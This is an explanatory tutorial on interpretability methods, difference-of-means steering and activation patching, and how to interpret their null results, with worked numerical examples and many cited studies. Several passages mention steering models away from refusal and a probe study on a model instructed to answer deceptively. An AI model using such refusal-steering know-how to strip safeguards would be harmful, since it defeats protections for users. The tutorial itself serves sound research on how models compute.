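# Difference-of-means steering and activation patching as causal tests, and how to read their null results

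## What it means for a model to use a direction

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs, mainly by examining their internal states. A standing question is whether a language model uses a piece of information that its internal state contains. For example, a model may label a sentence false because something inside it tracks falsehood, or only because the sentence looks unusual. To find out, researchers change the internal state mid-run and measure how the output changes. In *steering*, they add a fixed vector to the state. In *activation patching*, they replace part of the state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input.

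If the output changes, the researcher has found a cause of some kind. If no change shows up, the result is a *null result*. A null result may or may not mean that the model does not use the information, depending on what "using" means and which part of the internal state the researcher changed.

### Activations, directions and outcomes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers. For each token position, the model keeps a vector that starts as an encoding of the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector. The attention module brings in information from other positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what the vector at that position already holds.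 This running vector is called the *residual stream*. Its value after any layer is the starting vector plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Since layers only add to the vector, information that one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer adds its negative.

The values that the vectors take during a run are the model's *activations*, and a *site* is the layer and token position or positions at which a researcher reads or changes them. A *direction* is a vector of length one in the same space, and an activation's value along a direction is the dot product of the two. The architecture doesn't single out the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect a meaningful quantity to lie along one of them rather than along some other direction. The *linear representation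 hypothesis* is the idea that many concepts correspond to directions, so that an activation's value along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and increasing that value shifts the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list representations that don't fit it.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property needs only one direction and a threshold.

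The model turns its final vector into a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. For a question with two possible answers, the usual outcome measure is the *logit difference*, for example logit(True) − logit(False). This equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because each log probability is the logit minus the same constant. The logit difference also captures effects that a count of changed answers misses, such as an intervention that reduces the difference from 3 to 1 but leaves the answer as "True".

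### Three claims about one direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as the next word. Suppose that someone finds a direction, at the full stop that ends the statement, along which true and false statements differ. Three claims about it are easy to run together:

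- *It is readable.* A probe can tell true statements from false ones by their value along the direction.
- *It can move the output.* Changing the value along the direction changes the model's answer.
- *The model naturally uses it.* When nobody interferes, the differences in value that true and false statements produce are part of what makes the answers differ, and they act through the later layers that such statements normally engage.

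A direction that a probe can read may have little effect on anything the model does. The residual stream carries information forward, so a probe can still read a value long after the last layer that used it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Then they removed groups of features and measured how often the model's answer changed. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's True/False margin changed the answer on up to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.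 Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score almost five times as much as removing the shared ones.

Two directions can also classify statements about equally well but differ greatly in how much they change a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark built two truth directions from statements about cities, one by logistic regression and one by subtracting the mean activation of false statements from that of true statements. Both classified statements about Spanish vocabulary about equally well. When added to the activations of false Spanish statements in LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction closed 13% of the gap between the model's answers to false and to true statements, while the difference-of-means direction closed 77%. Part of this difference comes from the lengths of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would make its own probe score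 the average false statement like the average true one, which made the logistic-regression vector shorter. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) accounted for length by comparing directions at strengths that had equal side effects on unrelated text. The direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment still differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

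Changing the output by adding a direction also doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from text that makes no factual claims, by contrasting likely with unlikely final words. As a truth probe, it did worse than chance on some sets of statements, yet adding it to the false Spanish statements closed 70% of the gap. This may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (.95) on those statements, but in that case the answer moved towards TRUE along a direction that may have little to do with truth. Steering can also work only because the added vector is very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found effective steering vectors that were 77 and 26 times as long as the change the real task produces at the same site. When scaled down to the length of that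 change, the vectors did almost nothing.

The same paper also gives good evidence of use in one case. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a small puzzle and write down its state after every move. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they swapped the upcoming move for a different one, the predicted state changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer. The later layers applied the puzzle's rule to the altered value, as natural use requires.

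### A direction is not the concept

All three claims are about one direction. A claim about the concept of truth is broader, because the model may represent the concept at another site, along several directions, or in a form that no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues use refusal, the tendency of chat models to turn down harmful requests, as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards and away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

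The direction that separates true from false statements can also depend on the kind of statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for statements about cities was, in some layers, roughly at right angles to the direction for negations of those statements. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, though in the 70B model they agreed. A vector built from one kind of statement may therefore fail on another, or have the reverse effect, even in a model that separates true from false in both. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that such directions also respond to the surrounding text, including context that should have no bearing on whether the statement is true. One possible reason is that the concept occupies several dimensions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*,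 a paper on causal claims in interpretability, point out that probes trained on different data may then find different directions, each a valid but partial view of the same representation.

Nonlinear storage is hard to rule out. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of earlier layers, on 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 of them, steering worked although the lens did not recover the right answer at any layer. In 3, the lens recovered the answer but steering failed. A small nonlinear probe recovered the information in 5 of the 10. So the failure of a linear readout is weak evidence that a model lacks some information, and we have no reason to treat a failure to steer along a direction as stronger evidence.

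### Necessity, sufficiency and the need to intervene

Saying that a model uses part of its internal state, such as the value along a direction at one site, can mean that the part is necessary for a behaviour or that it is sufficient. The part is *necessary* on a given set of inputs if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is *sufficient* on those inputs if inserting the value it takes when the behaviour occurs produces the behaviour in runs that would otherwise lack it. Both definitions specify the inputs because a direction that is necessary for judging plain statements about cities could be irrelevant to judging their negations.

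Necessity and sufficiency can each occur without the other. If later layers can use either of two copies of a truth value, removing one copy does not change the answers, so neither copy is necessary. This is why Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not show that the information was unused. The answer may also depend on both the truth value and another signal, such as one indicating that the prompt has asked for a judgement. The truth value is then necessary, but inserting it has no effect where the other signal is missing. Steering is closer to a test of sufficiency, so a null result from steering provides little evidence about necessity.

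Observation alone cannot establish either property. Across Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth correlates at .85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones might track truth or probability. Varying the data helps distinguish the two. On the negated statements the correlation is −.63, and a probe that tracks only likelihood fails. But even a probe that passed every such check would show only that the information is present.

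Joshi and colleagues state the general principle using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which sorts questions into three levels. Their example is again refusal. An *associational* question asks whether certain activations occur along with refusal. An *interventional* question asks whether setting those activations to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses. A *counterfactual* question asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that it had complied with. Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported, often because they used verbs such as "encodes" that have no fixed causal meaning.

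Steering provides evidence at the interventional level. In Joshi and colleagues' analysis, it shows that the distribution of outputs varies with how much of the vector the researcher adds, so the vector can be used to control the outputs. Calling it the model's own variable for honesty or truth makes the further claim that the model's ordinary computation passes through it. The vector could instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that ordinary inputs never take. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of input and is specific to the concept. Ideally, they would also want a higher-level causal description of the computation in which changing the variable has the consequences it should.

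Their argument about successful steering applies equally to failed steering. A null result shows that the outputs did not detectably vary with the amount of the vector over the range the researcher tried. Concluding that the model has no such variable, or has one but does not use it, again requires assumptions from outside the experiment.

### The inference from a null result

Set out in steps, the usual reasoning is this:

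1. Steering along the direction had no effect on the output.
2. If the model used the direction, steering along it would have had an effect.
3. So the model does not use the direction.

The argument's form is valid, and published work uses similar reasoning. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, write that if their direction were a "causal lever" for risk-taking, steering along it should move the model's choices one way and steering against it should move them the other way. Steering did neither, though they limit their conclusion to one model, one layer and one steering method.

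The first premise is imprecise, since "no effect" means only that the experiment detected none. This is a statistical problem that more data or a proper interval around the estimate can address. The second premise is weaker, and more data of the same kind will not strengthen it. If a model naturally uses a direction, then some change along it matters when the change is the size that real inputs produce and is made at the right site, on inputs that engage the right pathways. For the second premise to hold, the specific vector tested must be one that would have changed the chosen measure when added at the chosen site, in the chosen amount, on the chosen prompts.

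An experiment's design alone can make half of the possible effects undetectable. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth from the activations without error, but small pushes along the direction it gave produced no ordered change in how often the model answered truthfully. The unsteered model had answered truthfully on none of the trials, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. A push towards falsehood would have left the rate at zero whether or not the model used the direction.

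## Building a difference-of-means vector and steering with it

To steer with a difference of means, a researcher takes two sets of inputs that differ in some property, subtracts the mean activation on one set from the mean on the other, and adds the resulting vector to the activations in new runs. This procedure leaves several choices open, each of which affects what a result means.

### The procedure

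In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used contrastive activation addition, a common version of difference-of-means steering, on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours, including a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones.

1. *Choose contrasting inputs.* Each question offers two answers, such as $10 now or $100 after a week. Braun made two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one.
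2. *Record activations.* Braun ran the model on both copies and saved the residual stream after layer 13, at the answer letter.
3. *Average and subtract.* If hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the two activations for question i, the difference-of-means vector over n questions is v = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), which equals μ⁺ − μ⁻, the difference between the two means. Braun used 250 questions.
4. *Add the vector.* On new questions, each activation h at layer 13 becomes h + c·v, where c is the coefficient.
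5. *Score the output.* The new prompts stop just before the answer letter. The score is m = logit(impatient letter) − logit(patient letter), and the steering effect is m with steering minus m without it. Braun tested on 500 questions that played no part in building the vector.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers and there were two questions. On the first, the activations are (10, 3, 1) with the impatient answer and (10, 0, 2) with the patient one. On the second, they are (12, 5, 4) and (12, 0, 3). The differences are (0, 3, −1) and (0, 5, 1), and their mean is v = (0, 4, 0). The large first number cancels because it is the same for both answers to each question, and the third cancels because its differences, −1 and 1, average to zero. With c = 0.5, a new activation (11, 1, 2) becomes (11, 3, 2). If this moves the logit difference from −0.5 to 0.7, the steering effect is 1.2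 and the impatient answer now has the higher logit.

### Choosing the inputs

The vector captures every average difference between the two sets, intended or not. Pairing helps because both members of a pair share a topic and wording, which then cancel. But if the impatient answer were always labeled B, the vector would contain "B rather than A" as well as impatience. The usual remedy is to assign the letters at random, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) describe in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

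Some properties belong to the whole input, so there is no natural pair. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) built refusal vectors from 128 harmful and 128 unrelated harmless instructions. The formula is still μ⁺ − μ⁻, but differences in subject or style now cancel only if the two sets happen to balance them.

The imbalance can be hard to notice. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering 500 concepts, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the responses that contained a concept, but took the responses without it from the Gemma model to be steered. A mean difference between these sets may partly reflect which model wrote the text.

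### Choosing where to read and where to add

The token position affects what the vector captures. Marks and Tegmark read activations at the full stop after each statement. They chose that position using a patching experiment, which is a better basis than convention. When they read at the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

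Steering may work poorly at an early layer because the model may not have computed the property yet, and at a late layer because little computation remains that could use it. Braun reports that the original study of contrastive activation addition usually found the best layers near the middle of the network, and that vectors lost much of their effect when applied far from the layer they came from.

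How well a vector detects a concept is a poor guide to which layer is best for steering. Wu and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference-of-means vector had an AUROC of 0.948 at layer 10 and 0.946 at layer 20, but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178. Many researchers therefore try several layers and keep the one that steers best. This is sound as long as they choose the layer using different inputs from those in the final test.

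The vector can be added at a different token position from the one where it was read. Braun read the vector at the answer letter but scored the model one token earlier, at the opening bracket. Marks and Tegmark changed only a few positions at the end of the statement. Sadeghi and Becker added their vectors from the last token of the prompt onwards, and Cheng and colleagues added theirs at every token of the prompt and the response.

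Adding the vector at one position tests a claim about that position, but later layers may still read the original value from another. Adding it at every position prevents this, but changes the run more in total, and if the output changes, the researcher doesn't learn which position mattered.

### Scoring the output

A logit difference covers only the answers the researcher specified in advance. To measure behaviour that shows up in longer text, researchers have the model write a response and another model judge it. Wu and colleagues had a judge score each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, then took the harmonic mean of the three scores.

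The harmonic mean is zero whenever any of the three scores is zero, so a fluent answer without the concept and incoherent text full of it both score zero. An average near zero could therefore mean that the vector did nothing or that it made the text incoherent. Anyone reporting a null result on such a measure should give the three scores separately.

### From coefficient to dose

A coefficient has no meaning on its own, because papers multiply it by different things. Let u = v/‖v‖ be the direction of the mean difference, where ‖v‖ is the length of v, and let α be the length of the vector that the researcher actually adds. Two ratios then make studies comparable:

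- α/‖v‖ is the step as a multiple of the gap between the two class means.
- α/σ is the step in standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the test inputs' values along u.

In the example with three numbers, ‖v‖ is 4 and the coefficient of 0.5 gives α = 2, or half the gap. If the values along u have a standard deviation of 2.5 over the test inputs, the dose is 0.8 standard deviations.

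*Genesis Steering* (2026) shows why the conversion matters. Its refusal vectors for the model Tülu-3-8B ranged in length from 2.8 to 5.9. The absolute step needed to flip the model's response to the median prompt varied little between vectors, but on one set of prompts it ranged from about 0.8 to 2.5 times the length of the raw vector, mainly because the vectors differed in length. Someone comparing raw coefficients would have thought the longer vectors were more effective.

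The four conventions below all reduce to the first ratio when the vector is a mean difference.

| Study | What the researcher sets | Length added (α) | Multiple of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | coefficient c on the raw vector | c‖v‖ | c |
| *Genesis Steering* | absolute step α along a unit vector | α | α/‖v‖ |
| Sadeghi and Becker | fraction a of the activation's own length | a‖h‖ | a‖h‖/‖v‖ |
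| Wu and colleagues | factor f times the largest value M seen along the direction | fM | fM/‖v‖ |

Steps set by the third convention may not be comparable across models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A step of a tenth of that length disrupted Gemma so much that they used a hundredth instead.

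The effect of a multiple of 1 also depends on the input. It moves the average input without the property to the mean of inputs that have it, but it moves the average input that already has the property past that mean by the full difference between the two means. A later section discusses whether such unnatural values can tell us about normal computation.

The effect need not grow with the steering coefficient. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personas. The intended trait became stronger at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. The response curves in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) were also not proportional to the coefficient, so no single slope can summarise them. A test at one large coefficient can therefore miss an effect that a smaller one would show. It is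 better to test several coefficients, both positive and negative, and report the whole curve.

### Why a probe's weights point another way

Even a good probe's weights can be a poor direction to steer along, because they have to cancel whatever obscures the signal as well as pick up the signal itself. The cancelling pulls them away from the direction in which the signal changes the data.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a distraction such as a heartbeat. The best readout of s is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1), even though x₂ contains no signal. Steering along those weights adds 1 to x₁ and subtracts 1 from x₂, which raises s by 2 but also lowers d by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged.

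*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) makes the correction explicit. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each class the coordinates have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The mean difference is (3, 0), but the LDA weights point along (1, 2). The classes are 3.0 standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 4.6 apart along the weights, so the weights are the better probe.

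They make a worse steering vector. A step of length 3 along the mean difference moves the centre of one class exactly to the centre of the other. A step of the same length along (1, 2) covers less than half of that distance and moves the second coordinate by 2.7, about seven times its standard deviation within a class, so the centre ends up where neither class has any data.

There is a simple way back from the weights to the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues proved that for any linear readout w, the pattern that the extracted signal leaves in the data is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the data together. For two classes, with a fraction π of the data in one of them, Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)vvᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ⁻¹v gives

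Σₕw = v + π(1 − π)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)v.

The bracket (vᵀΣ⁻¹v) is a number, so both terms point along v. The LDA weights and the mean difference are therefore the readout and the pattern of the same signal. They point the same way if the data within each class spread equally in all directions, but researchers don't find this in language models. Logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, estimates the same direction as LDA when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance.

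The mean difference v is not guaranteed to steer the model. For a small step δ, the logit difference changes by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. This gradient depends on the layers after the site, but the calculation of v uses no information about those layers, so how well v steers has to be measured.

### Measurements of the two directions

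Marks and Tegmark popularized the mean difference in 2023 under the name *mass-mean probe*. They steered with the plain difference but added the LDA correction to classify new statements of the kind they had trained on. The plain difference's large advantage over logistic regression in LLaMA-2-13B, described in the previous section, didn't fully carry over to the 70B model. With vectors built from statements about cities, the plain difference closed 58% of the gap when making false statements look true, and logistic regression closed 55%. When making true statements look false, logistic regression closed 99% and the plain difference 89%.

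Wu and colleagues later compared difference-of-means vectors with trained linear probes on 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They chose the steering strength for each method and concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The two methods detected concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 for the mean difference and 0.940 for the probe. At steering, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, so even the better vector was much less effective than prompting.

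Sadeghi and Becker went beyond comparing two fixed directions by measuring a whole family between them,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives an LDA-like probe, and as λ grows the direction turns towards the mean difference. They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself, for truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They held disruption equal across directions, measuring it as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

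Detection was best when λ was close to τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

Geometry explains much of that loss. The cosine between the probe-like directions and the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on disruption allowed steps along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. If only the part of a step that lies along the mean difference matters, these directions must steer weakly. This simple account predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations of model and concept.

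The mean difference was not always the best choice. For sentiment, intermediate directions steered 27–56% more strongly, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. When they removed an instruction before the truthfulness questions and changed how the prompt separated question and answer, the effect of Gemma's mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly. Equal disruption on Wikipedia sentences doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task.

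The mean difference is a sensible default direction for a steering test, unlike a probe's weights. Those weights include a correction for noise that makes the probe accurate, and that correction alone may explain a null result from steering along them.

### Adding a vector and removing a direction

Researchers also test directions by removing them. Projection subtracts an activation's value along the unit vector u and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged:

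h′ = h − (u·h)u.

Adding a vector along u shifts every input's activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between inputs. This tests whether a shift along u can change the output, which bears on sufficiency. Projecting out u instead gives every input the same value along u. Because that removes the variation inputs normally produce in this direction, it tests whether the output depends on that variation, which bears on necessity.

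Projection sets the value along u to zero, which may be far from neutral. Mayne and colleagues found that activations in Gemma-2-2B contain components that are present whatever the text. Along one direction, activations on random text had a strongly negative average value, so setting that value to zero would change them a lot. In the example with three numbers, the average values along u are 4 for impatient answers and 0 for patient ones, so projection gives every answer the average value of a patient one. Replacing the value with a typical one, m, avoids this: h′ = h − (u·h − m)u. With m = 2, every answer gets a value halfway between the two averages.

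The distinction between pattern and probe also matters when we remove a direction. In the LDA example, removing the mean difference leaves the two classes with identical means, so no linear classifier can separate them, but removing the probe's direction (1, 2) leaves them 2.6 standard deviations apart. If the model's behaviour survived removal of the probe's direction, that would probably be because most of the information was still there.

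### How an added vector reaches the output

The added vector becomes part of the input to MLPs and attention heads in later layers. In an attention head, it could change the attention scores, which determine how much the head draws from each earlier position, or the value vectors, which determine what the head copies from there, or both.

Cheng and colleagues separated these routes for refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each new token, they ran the model without steering, saved the attention weights, and reused them in a steered run, so that the steering vector could not change where any head attended. This reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the value vectors in the same way reduced it by 64%. Removing only the steering vector's direct contribution to the value vectors lowered performance by 47%, and removing its direct contribution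 to the MLPs lowered it by 45%. These losses overlap, so they don't sum to 100%.

Along the direct route through the value vectors, each head multiplies the added vector by fixed matrices, so its contribution points in the same direction on every input and only its size varies. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. In the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors by two other methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, so vectors that point in quite different directions can still work through much the same pathways.

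Attention scores may play a small role partly because the vector is added at every position. A head's attention weights depend only on the differences between its scores. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of position, adding the same vector everywhere shifts all the scores equally and leaves the weights unchanged, unless the vector also changes the head's query. A vector added at a single position doesn't shift all the scores equally, so it could redirect attention more easily. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, so it is unknown whether attention scores also play a small role for a concept that the model uses mainly to direct attention. Adding the vector at every position would be a poor test of such a concept.

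## Copying activations between runs: activation patching

Steering adds a vector built from many inputs. Activation patching instead copies an activation from one other run, so the model receives a value it computed for a real prompt. Other names for activation patching are interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

### One pair of prompts

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two landmarks. Suppose we want to know which internal states carry the landmark's identity when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

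1. *Choose a pair.* The base prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The source prompt, "The Louvre is in", has the same form but a different answer, "Paris".
2. *Do the source run.* Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. *Do the base run.* Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record logit(Paris) − logit(Rome).
4. *Overwrite.* Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one site with the saved one. Everything after that site recomputes from the new value.
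5. *Score.* Compare the new logit difference with the one from the base run.

If the logit difference is −4 in the base run, 4 in the source run and 2 in the patched run, switching the whole prompt has a total effect of 4 − (−4) = 8. The patch alone has an effect of 2 − (−4) = 6, or 75% of the total.

Whole-state patching replaces the full residual stream vector at a site. Researchers also patch the output of a single attention head or MLP. This is a smaller change because what other components have already written to the residual stream keeps its base value.

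Copying activations by position requires prompts that line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore patched only corruptions that replaced or misspelled words, since dropping or inserting words changes the number of tokens. When *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped the names of answer options, it could align 86% of the names. These results apply only to prompts that can be aligned.

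### Sweeping over layers and positions

Repeating the overwrite at every layer and position gives a map of effects. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains how to read one. If the prompts differ in a single token, patching that token's embedding before any layer has run produces the full effect. So does patching the last position after the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that activation. Between these two corners of the map, the effects show where the information has moved. If patching the differing token stops having an effect after some layer, the information needed for the answer has already been copied to other positions. The layer at which patching the last position starts to have an effect is where the information has arrived there.

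*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced such a transfer in Llama, on problems that add a number of days to a weekday. The number of days reached the last position at layer 15. Patching the weekday at its own position stopped affecting the output after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that a head in layer 18 copies the weekday to the last position.

A patch can also fail because it is applied at too early a layer. In *Deneb-Vritra*, copying the original states into certain marker tokens restored less than 5% of the effect before layer 13 but over 90% by layer 19. The early patches failed because information from the swapped names reached the markers again in layers 13 to 16 and overwrote what the patches had restored.

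A sweep also involves many significance tests. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched 36 layers of Qwen3-4B and counted an effect as significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, without correcting for the number of layers. If no layer had any effect, an average of nearly two of the 36 would still count as significant, so an isolated effect in a sweep should be confirmed on new prompts.

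When single MLPs show only weak effects, some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with summing the effects of patching each layer separately, using factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, patching the layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the peak of the summed effects. A peak in a windowed map therefore shows the effect of patching the whole window, and each layer in it may have only a small effect on its own.

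### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Many experiments use a *clean* prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a *corrupted* one, in which some change removes it. Patching can then go in either direction:

- *Denoising* copies clean activations into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the copied activations were sufficient to restore it.
- *Noising* copies corrupted activations into the clean run. If the behaviour disappears, the clean activations were necessary to maintain it.

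Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising test different things, since a state can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. A denoising patch also copies everything that earlier layers contributed to the state, so restoring the state after layer 20 can restore the answer even if layer 20 itself contributed nothing.

Neither landmark prompt is corrupted. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run both restores "Paris" and disrupts "Rome", so it counts as denoising if we track "Paris" and noising if we track "Rome". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also studied a pair of opposite behaviours, and treated the two patching directions as separate experiments because the model might not represent short-term and long-term preferences symmetrically. With pairs like these, it is best to use each prompt as the base in turn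 and report the results separately.

### Zeros, means and noise

A researcher can also replace an activation without a second prompt. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zeros, and *mean ablation* replaces it with the average activation over a set of prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero may not be a neutral value here either. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors means and activations from other prompts, because these remove only the information that varies across the prompts and keep what the prompts share, such as basic grammar.

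The choice of replacement values can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept one set of components intact and replaced all the others. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they came from a different input. Zeros preserved the prediction more often partly because they also removed components that normally push against the predicted answer.

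Setting a component's contribution to zero and patching in its value from another run are different tests, even when zero is a sensible baseline. Suppose the answer depends on the sign of a score, and the score is the sum of two contributions, each −0.5 on the base prompt and 1 on the source prompt. Patching either one raises the base score from −1 to 0.5 and flips the answer, but setting either one to zero raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist and that, without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.

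Another way to corrupt a run is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words. The researcher then restores clean activations one site at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping words, using the *indirect object identification* task, in which GPT-2 small should complete a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers copy the answer to the output. On clean prompts, they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the Name Movers recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. A failure to restore behaviour in a noised run may therefore reflect damage the noise did elsewhere in the model.

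### How the prompt pair fixes the question

Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about a location, so a component that only represents the language or the kind of sentence has much the same activation in both, and copying it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda would pair the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version to find where the model represents language, and would pair "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find what selects the attribute to recall.

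For the indirect object task, they list several ways to change the names, each of which traces something different:

| Change to "John and Mary … John" | New prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one name, keep the structure | John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names |
| Change which name is repeated | John and Mary … Mary | Both the answer's name and its position |
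| Exchange the two names everywhere | Mary and John … Mary | The answer's name, but not its position |
| Repeat neither name | John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Replace every name | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

Patching can miss components that matter, depending on which words in the prompt are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary", patching detected just one of the three Name Movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause, almost every technique they tried detected all three.

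The choice of source input doesn't always affect results this much. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried several kinds of source input on ESM-3, a protein language model that detects repeated sequences. All of them recovered a shared core of components, and the choice had more effect on how many extra components were found. Benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the input pairs in advance. MIB, an interpretability benchmark described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), supplies the source inputs for every example, so competing methods are tested on the same pairs.

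### Scoring a patch

Researchers usually report the share of the total effect that a patch produces. With m for the logit difference,

score = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base).

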